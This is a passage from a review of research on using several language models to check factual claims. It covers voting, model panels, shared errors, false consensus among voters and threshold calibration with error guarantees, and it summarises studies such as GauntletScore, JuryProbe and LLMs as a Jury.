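Used alone, the Tribunal was right on 164 claims, 22 fewer than a single reading by the same model. Its certificates were reasonably accurate, with 130 of 166 correct. But it abstained on 132 claims, almost half of the total. Pavlíček and colleagues counted each abstention as "not enough evidence", which was the right label for only 34 of those claims. The single reading was right on 63 of the same 132.

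Some abstentions look avoidable. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the Tribunal, the Advocate, Challenger and Auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim. The program rejected the finding because the Auditor had dated the figures to 2017–2020 and the claim included no dates. The other five versions also abstained, although three of the models had refuted the claim when asked once.

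The Tribunal was more useful as a second check on the single reading. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it certified one, and the single reading's verdict when it abstained, gave the right answer on 195 claims. This corrected 16 of the single reading's verdicts and changed 7 from right to wrong, almost the same result as the vote of five.

This similarity makes sense if the Tribunal is mostly a second reading by the Auditor. When the team tried different models in each role, two versions with the same Auditor ended with the same result on 85% to 95% of claims, even when the proposing models differed. Changing only the size of the Auditor's model lowered this agreement to between 72% and 75%.

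Using an Auditor from another model family did not make the errors more independent. Among the claims that Qwen 27B got wrong when asked once, 24 of 52 certificates were wrong when Qwen 27B was also the Auditor, and 32 of 59 were wrong when Gemma was the Auditor.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", one of the remaining passages was about a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, the Auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The same model, asked once, had correctly declined to decide. Three roles filled by one model can all accept the same misreading.

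### Larger models that declined to decide

The larger models did worse mainly because they returned "not enough evidence" too often. Qwen 27B gave this verdict on 151 claims and Qwen 9B on 93, although it was the correct verdict for only 45. When Qwen 27B gave any other verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for Qwen 9B.

One claim named two men and said they were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B returned "supported", which matched the annotators' label. Qwen 27B and Gemma returned "not enough evidence" because nothing in the evidence linked the names to the event. Their verdict is defensible, and arguably correct under the prompt, which required evidence for the whole claim.

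Because of the sample's make-up, this caution greatly lowered accuracy. The team chose 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, and 45 for each of the other two labels, so that a system could not score well by always answering "refuted". Qwen 27B judged 73 refuted claims correctly, against 74 for Qwen 9B, but only 44 supported ones, against 72.

Supported claims are less common in AVeriTeC itself. Of 200 claims that the same group had used earlier, 19% were supported and 63% were refuted. If each procedure kept its accuracy on each label, that mix would cut Qwen 27B's deficit from 10 points to about 5. It would also raise the gain from the vote of five from 3.3 points to nearly 6. This is only a rough estimate, since most of that gain comes from nine refuted claims.

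The result is weak evidence about larger models in general, because the researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. A prompt written for the larger models might have closed the gap.

### Why other tests found no gain

In an earlier test, Pavlíček and colleagues used web pages retrieved for each claim instead of prepared evidence. A single reading by a 9B Qwen model was right on 50 of 100 claims. A vote among eight of the model's verdicts was right on 48 and used eight times as many tokens, and the Tribunal was right on 47. On a second set of 100 claims, the single reading was right on 39, the Tribunal alone on 36, and the single reading with the Tribunal's replacements on 42. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 claims in the first set and 60 in the second.

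The loss of two claims is consistent with the later gain of ten. The earlier test's 95% interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4, which includes the later test's gain of 3.3 points.

The verdicts were also about equally unstable in both tests. The vote changed whether the verdict was right on 10% of claims in the earlier test and 8% in the later one. It corrected the verdict on 4 of 10 such claims in the earlier test, but on 17 of 24 in the later one.

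Better evidence could explain this. The prepared packets contained the annotators' findings, so a wrong verdict was more likely to be a slip that most other readings would avoid. Retrieved pages may lack the decisive fact, and then most readings can be wrong. But ten claims are too few to confirm this, and the two tests used different claims with a different mix of labels.

An older study, *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), asked 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge each news statement five times from memory. On 300 of these statements, half of them true, voting at temperature 0 changed the F1 score by at most about half a point. The models gave nearly the same verdicts every time, and there were no passages to shuffle, so voting could correct very little.

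Voting made no real difference at any temperature up to 1. It helped most of the models at higher temperatures, where single answers became much less accurate. There, voting mostly corrected errors that the high temperature had caused, and a lower temperature would have avoided those errors without voting.

Repetition could not fix the errors that remained at temperature 0. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 accepted 27 of the 150 false statements as true, and all five versions that Mirza and colleagues tested accepted the same nine false statements.

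In all these tests, repetition could correct little because few claims had verdicts that varied between runs but were usually right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from the first few votes, mainly because they reduced sampling noise. For a system that supplies evidence, shuffling the passages at a low temperature is probably a better way to vary the verdicts than raising the temperature, which adds errors that the vote must then remove.

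## Does a panel of different models beat its best member at checking claims?

Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, so voting among them can correct more of their errors. In fact-checking tests, panels of different models have usually done better than a typical member. Few tests compare the panel with its best member, and the results of those tests are mixed.

### GauntletScore and its three readers

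In *GauntletScore*, the largest of these tests, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) evaluated a system sold by their own company, Genstrata. They ran it on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark for checking whether a document supports a claim. The benchmark has more than doubled since *MiniCheck* introduced it, because it now includes RAGTruth, a large dataset.

GauntletScore uses three models, called readers, each from a different provider. Readers A and B are commercial decision models, which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model, which is slower and costs more per call. Hobbs and Hinson keep the readers' names, the prompts and the thresholds secret, but they published the system's verdict on every claim, so anyone can check the score.

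The system first identifies the type of claim and what needs checking. It then splits the claim into parts and turns each part into a multiple-choice question for the readers. Readers A and B also judge the whole claim against the whole document. If both find it supported with high confidence, the system accepts it. Otherwise, Reader C checks it too. The system accepted 5,911 claims without Reader C, a fifth of the total, and was right on 98.7% of them.

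The system combines the answers by starting at even odds and multiplying the odds by a factor for each answer, much as log-odds weighting does, but it limits how far any one answer can move them. If the limit were 4, for example, one favourable answer would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and two would give 16 to 1, or 94%. The system counts evidence that shares an origin only once, and it treats the whole claim as true only if all its parts are.

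The condition for contradictions is stricter, because an answer that contradicts the claim counts only if a second reader agrees with it. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. For the benchmark, the system passed only claims that reached the top verdict level, "confirmed", so a claim could fail for lack of support even if no two readers contradicted it.

Hobbs and Hinson chose these rules on the benchmark's development claims and froze the system before running it on any test claims. They then ran it once on each test claim, under a stopping plan they had committed to in advance. It scored 79.3% on a fresh batch of development claims and 79.5% on the test, so they probably did not overfit the rules to the development data. The test labels are public, though, so the reader models and every other model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

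### A small lead, and where it comes from

GauntletScore averaged 79.51% balanced accuracy over the benchmark's eleven datasets, 1.66 percentage points above Reader A alone (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and 2.17 above Reader B alone (1.29 to 3.06).

Hobbs and Hinson tested the panel's best member, Reader C, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.63%, and the full panel scored 80.00%. The interval for the difference is −0.66 to 1.37 points, so the panel may be slightly better or slightly worse than Reader C. The panel also scored about the same as nimble-v4-max, a single model with 27 billion parameters that scores 79.45% on the public leaderboard.

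Even the lead over Reader A depends heavily on one dataset. On AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore beat Reader A by 9.3 points. Without that dataset, GauntletScore's average lead falls from 1.66 points to 0.90. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, of which GauntletScore caught 33 and Reader A caught 21.

Much of this gain probably came from splitting the claims. GauntletScore was right on 15 AggreFact-CNN claims that Reader A got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time to find one wrong detail. A single model could do the same if given the sentences separately.

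Strict checking of each part also causes errors. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore scored 3.9 points below Reader A. It often rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. In a sample of 16 supported claims that it rejected, Readers A and B had both judged nine correctly when they assessed each claim as a whole. AI agents, not humans, read this sample.

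Readers A and B together overruled Reader C on only 175 claims, which provide the clearest evidence about the vote itself. The pair was right on 144 of them, so overruling Reader C produced 113 more correct verdicts than following it would have, a gain equal to 0.4% of all the claims.

Tuning may also account for part of the lead. Hobbs and Hinson set the system's thresholds on development claims, but when they tested a reader alone, they counted any probability of at least 0.5 as "supported". Readers A and B were lenient at that threshold, so a stricter one might have raised their balanced accuracy without any vote.

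### A different mix of errors

The panel and its members differ more in the errors they make than in their overall scores. The first three columns below give results for the sample of 2,992 claims. The last applies the same rates to 200 claims of which 160 are false, the mix used earlier to explain the accuracy measures:

| | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Wrong verdicts in 200 claims |
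|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 43 |
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 56 |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 58 |
| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 41 |

Compared with Reader C, GauntletScore rejected fewer supported claims but also caught fewer unsupported ones. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, but the differences almost cancel out in balanced accuracy. They arose because Reader C was the strictest of the three readers but could not get a claim rejected as contradicted unless another reader agreed.

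By contrast, GauntletScore caught about ten percentage points more of the unsupported claims than Readers A and B did, but kept about seven points fewer of the supported ones. This trade improves balanced accuracy but can reduce the number of correct verdicts when most claims are supported, as 78% were in the full test. The published rates for each dataset imply that Reader A alone was right on about 86% of all claims and GauntletScore on about 82%, a difference of more than 1,100 claims.

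The best choice therefore depends on the claims and on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. This is a good reason to prefer the panel to Reader C for reviewing mostly accurate documents, but a weaker one when most of the claims are false, as with rumours. On the mix in the last column, Reader C makes slightly fewer errors than the panel and passes about 33 false claims, compared with the panel's 36.

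Shared errors appear to have eliminated most of this panel's potential gain from voting. If three models with these rates erred independently, a simple majority vote would accept about 95% of supported claims and flag about 80% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy would be around 88%, eight points above GauntletScore's. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between the datasets.

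### Ten small models in place of a large one

A panel can also be useful without beating every individual model, if it costs much less. RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), combines ten open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters each. Like GauntletScore, it checks whether a text is faithful to its source.

RAIM's combiner is a trained logistic regression. It is "cross-fitted", which means the training data is divided into parts and the prediction for each part comes from a regression fitted to the others. This avoids scoring the regression on the same data it was fitted to, which would make the combiner look more accurate than it is.

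Hobbs and Hinson report that RAIM's balanced accuracy on eight benchmarks was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier model, at about one sixty-fourth of the price. For someone screening a large volume of text, the savings could easily be worth the lower accuracy.

This comparison has the same limitation as Verga and colleagues' comparison of three small models with GPT-4. The frontier model was not a member of the panel, so the result does not show that ten small models do better than the best of them. If the best small model came almost as close to the frontier model as the panel did, using it alone would save most of the remaining cost. RAIM does include a test that uses the models' own outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member.

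Hobbs and Hinson also describe *Jev-as-a-Judge* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which paired a decision model with a frontier model on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two models were about equally accurate but made different errors, which should make them good candidates for combining. The system sent a claim to the frontier model only when the decision model was unsure, rather than having both models vote. This changed the cost more than the accuracy.

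### When a trained combiner helps

An earlier attempt to combine two very different models did not pay off. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, describe the system that came third in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. GPT-4o read ten passages about a claim, wrote questions and answers based on them, and rated each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The team converted the ratings into probabilities with the softmax function:

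p(v) = e^r(v) / Σ e^r(u)

Here r(v) is the rating of verdict v, and the sum runs over all four verdicts. Ratings of 2 for "supported", 5 for "refuted", 4 for "conflicting evidence" and 2 for "not enough evidence" become probabilities of 3%, 68%, 25% and 3%.

The second member was DeBERTaV3, a much smaller model that the team had trained on AVeriTeC claims. It read the questions and answers that GPT-4o had written and gave its own probabilities. The team then averaged the two models' probabilities, giving the small model a weight of 50%, 30% or 10%. Suppose the small model gave 80% to "conflicting evidence" and 10% to "refuted" in the example above. With equal weights, "conflicting evidence" would win by 53% to 39%, but if the small model's weight were 30%, "refuted" would win by 51% to 42%.

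None of these weights improved the full system enough to justify the extra model. Tuning the weights on some of the development claims produced no large improvement on the rest. The team also trained a logistic regression to combine the two models, but it never returned "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". Both labels are rare in AVeriTeC, and a combiner trained to maximize correct verdicts can learn to ignore rare labels.

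The small model could add little in this design because it saw only the evidence that GPT-4o had selected and rewritten, so it couldn't correct a failed search or a misread passage. It was also worse than GPT-4o at judging claims. Its macro-F1 was 0.71 even with evidence prepared by human annotators. Ullrich and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better by writing the evidence and the verdict together, and they entered the competition without the small model.

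In the first test by the group behind the Tribunal, a trained combiner was more accurate than the best single detector, but a majority vote was not. Pavlíček and colleagues recall that they ran four detectors on 300 claims from FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia. They chose detectors that they expected to fail in different ways, including one that checked claims against evidence and an early version of the Tribunal.

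These results are consistent with each other because a combiner, unlike a majority vote, can learn to follow the best detector by default and overrule it only when the others have a good record of correcting it.

The FEVER test is only weak evidence for trained combiners in general. It was presented as a trial run, and 300 claims are few for both training a combiner and measuring a small gain. Its artificial claims, based on Wikipedia, also differ from real rumours. The logistic regression failed on AVeriTeC's real claims, but that test also used different models and gave both of them the same evidence.

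In the related task of grading mathematical proofs, a majority vote of three models also did worse than the best of the three, at roughly five times the cost (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, 2026).

### Three judges in a mock courtroom

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) presents PROClaim, a system in which three judges from different model families vote on claims about COVID-19. Two other models first argue for and against a claim, search research abstracts for evidence, and then swap sides. The judges (DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3-405B and Qwen3-235B) each read the full record and return a separate verdict.

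The panel of three judges was right on 98 of 120 claims (81.7%), and a version of the system with one judge was right on 94 (78.3%). The two extra judges added only about 8% to the number of tokens, because the debate uses most of them.

The gain of four claims is too small to be convincing. Three runs of the same system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, so chance differences between runs were much larger than the panel's apparent benefit. A single call to GPT-5-mini, the model that argued for the claims in PROClaim, was right on 103 claims (85.8%) with retrieved evidence but no debate.

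The judges seem well suited to voting because they agreed with the correct labels to a similar degree but had different weaknesses. When Chowdhury and colleagues combined the three runs, the kappas were 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.43 for Hermes and 0.47 for Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 refuted claims too readily, Hermes often returned "inconclusive" on true ones, and Qwen3 was the most balanced.

The way PROClaim counts verdicts makes it hard to tell whether the panel's vote beat its best judge. It treats an "inconclusive" verdict from the panel as "supported", by analogy with the presumption of innocence. All the test claims were either supported or refuted, and the judges tended to return "refuted" or "inconclusive" too often. The rule therefore counted some of the panel's inconclusive verdicts on true claims as correct. The kappas for single judges appear to treat "inconclusive" as a disagreement with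 the label, so they aren't comparable with the panel's accuracy.

The rule would also be dangerous in a misinformation detector. A new rumour often has little published evidence against it, so the judges may well find the evidence inconclusive, and PROClaim would then label the rumour true.

### A panel with a leader

*Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (Kula and Tamajka, 2026) tests panels of three open-weight models that first answer separately. If their answers match, the system returns that answer. If they don't, a fourth model moderates a discussion of up to 20 rounds and decides alone if the others can't agree. The results therefore combine the effects of voting and discussion. None of the models can search for evidence, because the system is meant to spot disinformation before fact-checkers have debunked it.

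On 152 Polish texts, the panel was 88% accurate, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2, which was not a member. The panel caught 48 of the 49 disinformation texts but also flagged 17 of the 103 genuine ones. Judging by its reported scores, GPT-5.2 caught about 41 and wrongly flagged about six. The panel therefore made more errors overall but missed far less disinformation. GauntletScore's vote had the opposite effect when compared with Reader C, so voting does not in itself make a system stricter or more lenient.

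Kula and Tamajka report scores for the system and one of its members on a different task, deciding whether Bulgarian tweets contain a factual claim that someone could check. The system was right on 80% of 329 tweets, and LLaMA-3.1-405B alone was right on 78%, a difference of six or seven tweets. LLaMA served as both the leader and one of the three other members. Kula and Tamajka give no scores for the other two members on this task, so LLaMA may not have been the best of them.

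A 2025 system by Avram, Groza and Lecu combined four detectors and was more accurate than any one of them. One was a conventional statistical classifier, one checked Wikipedia, one looked for incoherent text, and one compared the text with facts collected from the web. As in the FEVER test, the detectors differed in how they worked and what information they used. Those differences may matter more than which company trained each model.

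### Panels and their members compared

The table covers the panels that have a score for at least one member, and adds Kohli's nine models on MNLI for comparison. GauntletScore's figures are balanced accuracy, and the others are plain accuracy. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Members | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a claim supported by a document? (2,992 claims) | GauntletScore's Readers A, B and C | 78.7% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
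| Is a claim about COVID-19 true? (120 claims) | DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3-405B and Qwen3-235B, after a debate | 78.3% (one judge) | – | 81.7% |
| Does a Bulgarian tweet contain a checkable claim? (329 tweets) | LLaMA-3.1-405B, Nemotron Ultra and Qwen3-235B, with a leader | – | 78% (only member tested alone) | 80% |
| How do two short texts relate? (1,000 MNLI items) | Kohli's nine models | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

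## Can a unanimous verdict be trusted?

A system that polls several models needs a rule for when to accept their verdict and when to abstain, for example by passing the claim to a person. An obvious rule is to accept unanimous verdicts. Agreement is often a useful signal, but this rule fails when every model labels a false claim as true.

### Why systems rely on agreement

A voting system can measure agreement from the votes it already has, without correct answers or access to a model's internal activity. Agreement would be very strong evidence if the models erred independently, but they share errors. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, their verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

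*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence. It used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those shared answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement less often (62%), and its shared answers were wrong less often (36%).

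In a small follow-up with models from two companies, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

Ding found that agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping once the runs reached a consensus cut the number of runs by 60% without raising the error rate. This works because further runs are unlikely to change an answer that the early runs agree on, whether or not it is right.

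Some systems accept any unanimous verdict and send only disputed claims to a stronger check. They can't catch a *false consensus*, a false claim that every voter accepts, because it never reaches the stronger check. Improving that check therefore wouldn't help.

### How often three models accept the same false claim

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin measured false consensus in a panel of three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B). They took true claims from FEVER and made false copies, 300 with an altered number and 300 with an altered name. One copy gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as 14 July 2013 instead of 12 July, and all three models accepted it. The models judged each claim from memory and then again with a trusted reference text.

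To measure how far shared errors raise the rate of false consensus, Zhou and Lin use the *false-consensus lift*:

lift = (share of false claims that all voters accept) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

Here pᵢ is the share of false claims that voter i accepts, so the denominator is the rate at which independent voters would all accept a false claim. On 190 false scientific claims from SciFact, Llama accepted 23%, Qwen 10% and Gemma 43%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.23 × 0.10 × 0.43, or about 1% of the claims, which is about two. All three accepted ten, or 5.3%, so the lift is a little over 5.

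On claims with altered numbers, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.40, and all three models accepted a false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That ratio is based on the 214 false claims that GPT-4o could identify as false, so that very hard claims would not inflate it. All three models accepted 15.9% of those claims. Across all 300 claims with altered numbers, all three accepted 19.3%, and the ratio was 2.7.

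Lift can be high even when false consensus is rare. For altered names the lift was 18.1, but the three models unanimously accepted only 3.1% of the false claims. In a third set, with altered attributes, a single shared error among 296 claims produced a lift of 54.6. When each voter rarely accepts false claims, the expected rate of false consensus is so close to zero that one shared error produces a very large ratio.

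### Which claims should the system check?

Zhou and Lin compared several rules for deciding when to give the panel a reference. They tested each rule on 150 true and 150 false claims, and averaged the results over ten random selections:

| Rule | Altered numbers: false claims accepted | Altered numbers: true claims accepted | Altered names: false claims accepted | Altered names: true claims accepted |
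|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the majority accepts | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Accept only what all three accept | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Check disputed claims against a reference | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the disputed claims left 20.1% of the altered numbers accepted, the same share that all three models had accepted from memory. Checking every claim that the majority accepted caught all the altered numbers and took only slightly more references, about 151 for the 300 claims compared with 140 for the disputed ones.

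For altered numbers, requiring unanimity did not make accepted claims more likely to be true. Half the test claims were true, compared with 58% of the claims that a majority accepted and 58% of those that all three models accepted. Requiring the third vote removed true and false claims in equal proportion. For altered names, unanimity raised the share of accepted claims that were true from 84% to 92%.

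Those shares would be lower for a misinformation detector that checks mostly false claims. If four claims in five were false and the models accepted the same proportions of true and false claims, only a quarter of the altered-number claims that all three accepted would be true.

Checking only the accepted claims leaves in place any wrong rejections the models made from memory, which affected 42% of the true claims in the altered-number test. Checking every claim would recover them but needs twice as many references.

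The perfect results with references are a best case. Each false claim was a slightly edited version of a true claim that the reference supported, so the models only had to spot a changed number or name. The models were also small, and when they judged claims with altered numbers from memory, they did only slightly better than chance.

*JuryProbe* is also the name of a diagnostic for whether a panel needs references. It is run on a sample of claims with known answers, and the rule is to check all accepted claims if the panel's average error correlation exceeds 0.15, its lift exceeds 1.5, and the excess is unlikely to be chance. These conditions held in every test with altered numbers and names, so the diagnostic gave the same results in those tests as always checking accepted claims, and the improvement came entirely from the references.

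### Scientific claims and poor retrieval

The SciFact claims are a harder test because nobody made the false ones by editing the reference. Zhou and Lin used 190 true and 190 false claims, and also tried a panel of larger models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B):

| Panel and evidence | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, from memory | 40 | 113 |
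| Small models, accepted claims checked against the right abstract | 3 | 96 |
| Small models, accepted claims checked against three retrieved sentences | 4 | 62 |
| Larger models, from memory | 44 | 139 |
| Larger models, accepted claims checked against the right abstract | 2 | 121 |

The retrieved sentences came from a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for only 44% of the false claims. The panel still accepted very few false claims, but it also accepted far fewer true ones. The models probably rejected many claims just because the retrieved text did not address them. The study did not test searches that return a misleading source.

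The three larger models recognised more of the true claims than the small models did, but they also unanimously accepted 21 false ones, compared with 10 for the small models. Checking only disputed claims would therefore have missed about twice as many false claims with the larger models.

References can also make a panel worse. In a control test, Zhou and Lin added a contradiction to true claims, such as two years in an impossible order, so that a reader could spot the error without looking anything up. The majority accepted 1.3% of these claims from memory, but 13.8% when the models always had a reference. The models had to judge whether the claim was consistent with the reference, which supported the original claim but contained nothing about the addition.

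Checking only the claims that the panel accepted avoids this problem, because the check can then only turn acceptances into rejections. It lowered the share of false claims accepted to 0.9%. According to the diagnostic, no references were needed here, which saved about 85 references per 300 claims. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, but the control was artificial, and no set of natural claims clearly showed that the panel could safely do without references.

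### The case for using agreement to abstain

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, presents more favourable evidence. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered questions in maths, science and general knowledge once, without seeing one another's work. Abstaining whenever they disagreed raised accuracy on every test, including these four:

| Test | Accuracy on all questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
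|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, a user who accepts only unanimous answers leaves 15% of the questions unanswered and almost never gets a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, nearly a third of the unanimous answers are wrong, and no rule based on agreement is stricter than unanimity.

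Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. In its simplest form,

floor = sᵏ × β

where β is the all-wrong rate, k is the number of voters, and s is the probability that a wrong voter gives the most popular wrong answer. The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options and wrong answers coincide more often than on open-ended maths problems.

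Results from maths may not carry over to fact-checking, because a true-or-false claim has only one wrong verdict. In the formula, s is then 1 and the floor equals β. Suppose three models are each right 74% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.53. Under Liu's model of how difficulty varies between questions, all three are wrong on 13.1% of questions. If a wrong model gives the popular wrong answer half the time (s = 0.5), the floor is 0.5³ × 13.1%, or 1.6%, and unanimous answers are right 97% of the time. On true-or-false claims, only 82% of the same models' unanimous verdicts would be right.

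The floors for GPQA and MMLU-Pro deserve some caution, because the overall scores look low for models this strong. Liu inspected all six GPQA questions on which all four models were marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were correct but in a form the grading software did not recognise. In another case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The remaining errors also seemed to come from shared habits of reasoning, and agreement can't reveal errors of that kind.

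Liu also tested a system that asks two models first and adds the other two only if they disagree. On MATH-500, it matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per question instead of four. This does not show that agreement between two models is reliable, because two models that agree already hold half of the four votes, and the other two could at most tie with them.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

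None of these rules lets a user choose an acceptable error rate in advance. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) try to provide this by limiting the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. This rate can be much higher than the false-accept rate. In the earlier invented example of 200 claims, the false discovery rate was 47% and the false-accept rate was 20%.

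Their method lowers the system's confidence in a claim when the voters' scores differ. Suppose three voters give one claim scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another claim scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7. Both average 0.9, but if the penalty is the standard deviation, the first claim's score stays at 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.76. The system then accepts only claims whose penalised score exceeds a threshold.

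The threshold comes from a calibration method called *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The method uses a sample of claims with known answers that were not used to build the system. For each possible threshold, it assumes that the true error rate is above the limit, and rejects that assumption only if the sample contains too few errors to be explained by luck. A correction for testing several thresholds makes each test stricter. The system can then use whichever passing threshold accepts the most claims.

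*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a version of this test that shows why a strict limit is hard to meet. Suppose the limit is 2% and a threshold accepts 300 claims from the sample. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, we would expect six errors. The chance of seeing at most one would be 1.7%, and the chance of seeing at most two would be 6.0%. At the usual 5% level, the threshold therefore passes with one error but fails with two, even though two errors in 300 is only 0.7%.

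A score that better separates true claims from false ones lets a threshold accept more true claims while staying within the risk limit. With a risk limit of 2%, Kostka and Chudziak report a recall of 71.7% with the disagreement penalty, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods. But the penalty has no effect on a false claim that all the voters accept with equal confidence, because their scores do not differ.

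### Does the guarantee survive a shared error?

The guarantee assumes that future claims resemble the calibration sample. Wang and colleagues' version requires calibration and future questions to be independent draws from the same distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, under this condition, the limit can fail only if the calibration sample happens to be unrepresentative, and the user can choose how small the probability of that is.

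This kind of guarantee, which limits errors among accepted claims, can hold even when the voters share errors, if those errors are as common in the calibration sample as among future claims. The method counts a false claim that every voter accepts like any other error, and chooses a stricter threshold if there are too many errors. If no threshold is strict enough, the system accepts nothing. But the limit applies to accepted claims as a group, so it is little help in judging a particular rumour, and the false claims the system accepts will often be ones on which the voters agree.

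The guarantee does not cover a new kind of shared error. Suppose a system accepts 700 of 1,000 true claims and 14 of 1,000 false ones, which is a false discovery rate of 2%. If a new rumour that every model labels as true then makes up 50 of the 1,000 false claims, the system accepts about 63 false claims and the rate rises to 8%. Even without a new rumour, the rate would rise to 7% if false claims became four times as common as true ones. Either change seems likely in a system that checks whatever is spreading online.

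Zhou and Lin tested how such a change affects their own diagnostic, which offers no formal guarantee. They calibrated it on the self-contradictory claims, for which it recommended no references, and then replaced the false claims with ones containing altered numbers. The panel then accepted 42.9% of the false claims, up from 1.3%. Repeating the calibration with 95 new false claims detected the change in all ten trials, but in only three of ten when altered names made up just a tenth of the false claims.

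Meeting an error target also doesn't show that agreement is a good signal. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) used three models' agreement to filter AI-written biographies, each containing about 41 claims. Their target was for at least 90% of the filtered biographies to contain no unsupported claims, and they counted an empty biography as a success. Filtering by agreement met the target but kept only 3.1% of the supported claims and left 60% of the biographies empty. Filtering by random scores also met the target but kept only 0.6% of the supported claims, so agreement was much better than chance at choosing what to keep.

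Such guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the labels in the calibration sample. In an audit by Rahali and colleagues, an AI judge with access to Wikipedia missed 9 of 28 claims that people had found to be unsupported. If a model labels the calibration claims and makes some of the same errors as the voting models, the method will count those errors as correct verdicts.

Unanimous verdicts all have the same vote score, so a system needs information other than the votes to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues collected eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, to each question in a medical exam set. All eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

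The researchers therefore had the model search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer eight more times with that evidence in the prompt. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong, and in only 3% to 6% of cases where it was right. The evidence itself caused these changes, since on the medical exam set, merely telling the model to challenge its answer changed none of the 746 verdicts, and giving it irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong ones.

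The system combined this test with a measure of whether the eight written explanations supported one another. Under a 15% error limit, it answered 55% of the unanimous exam questions and got 9% of those wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous answers. The improvement is modest because the search for counter-evidence did not rule out most of the wrong answers.

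## Does it help to let different sources vote?

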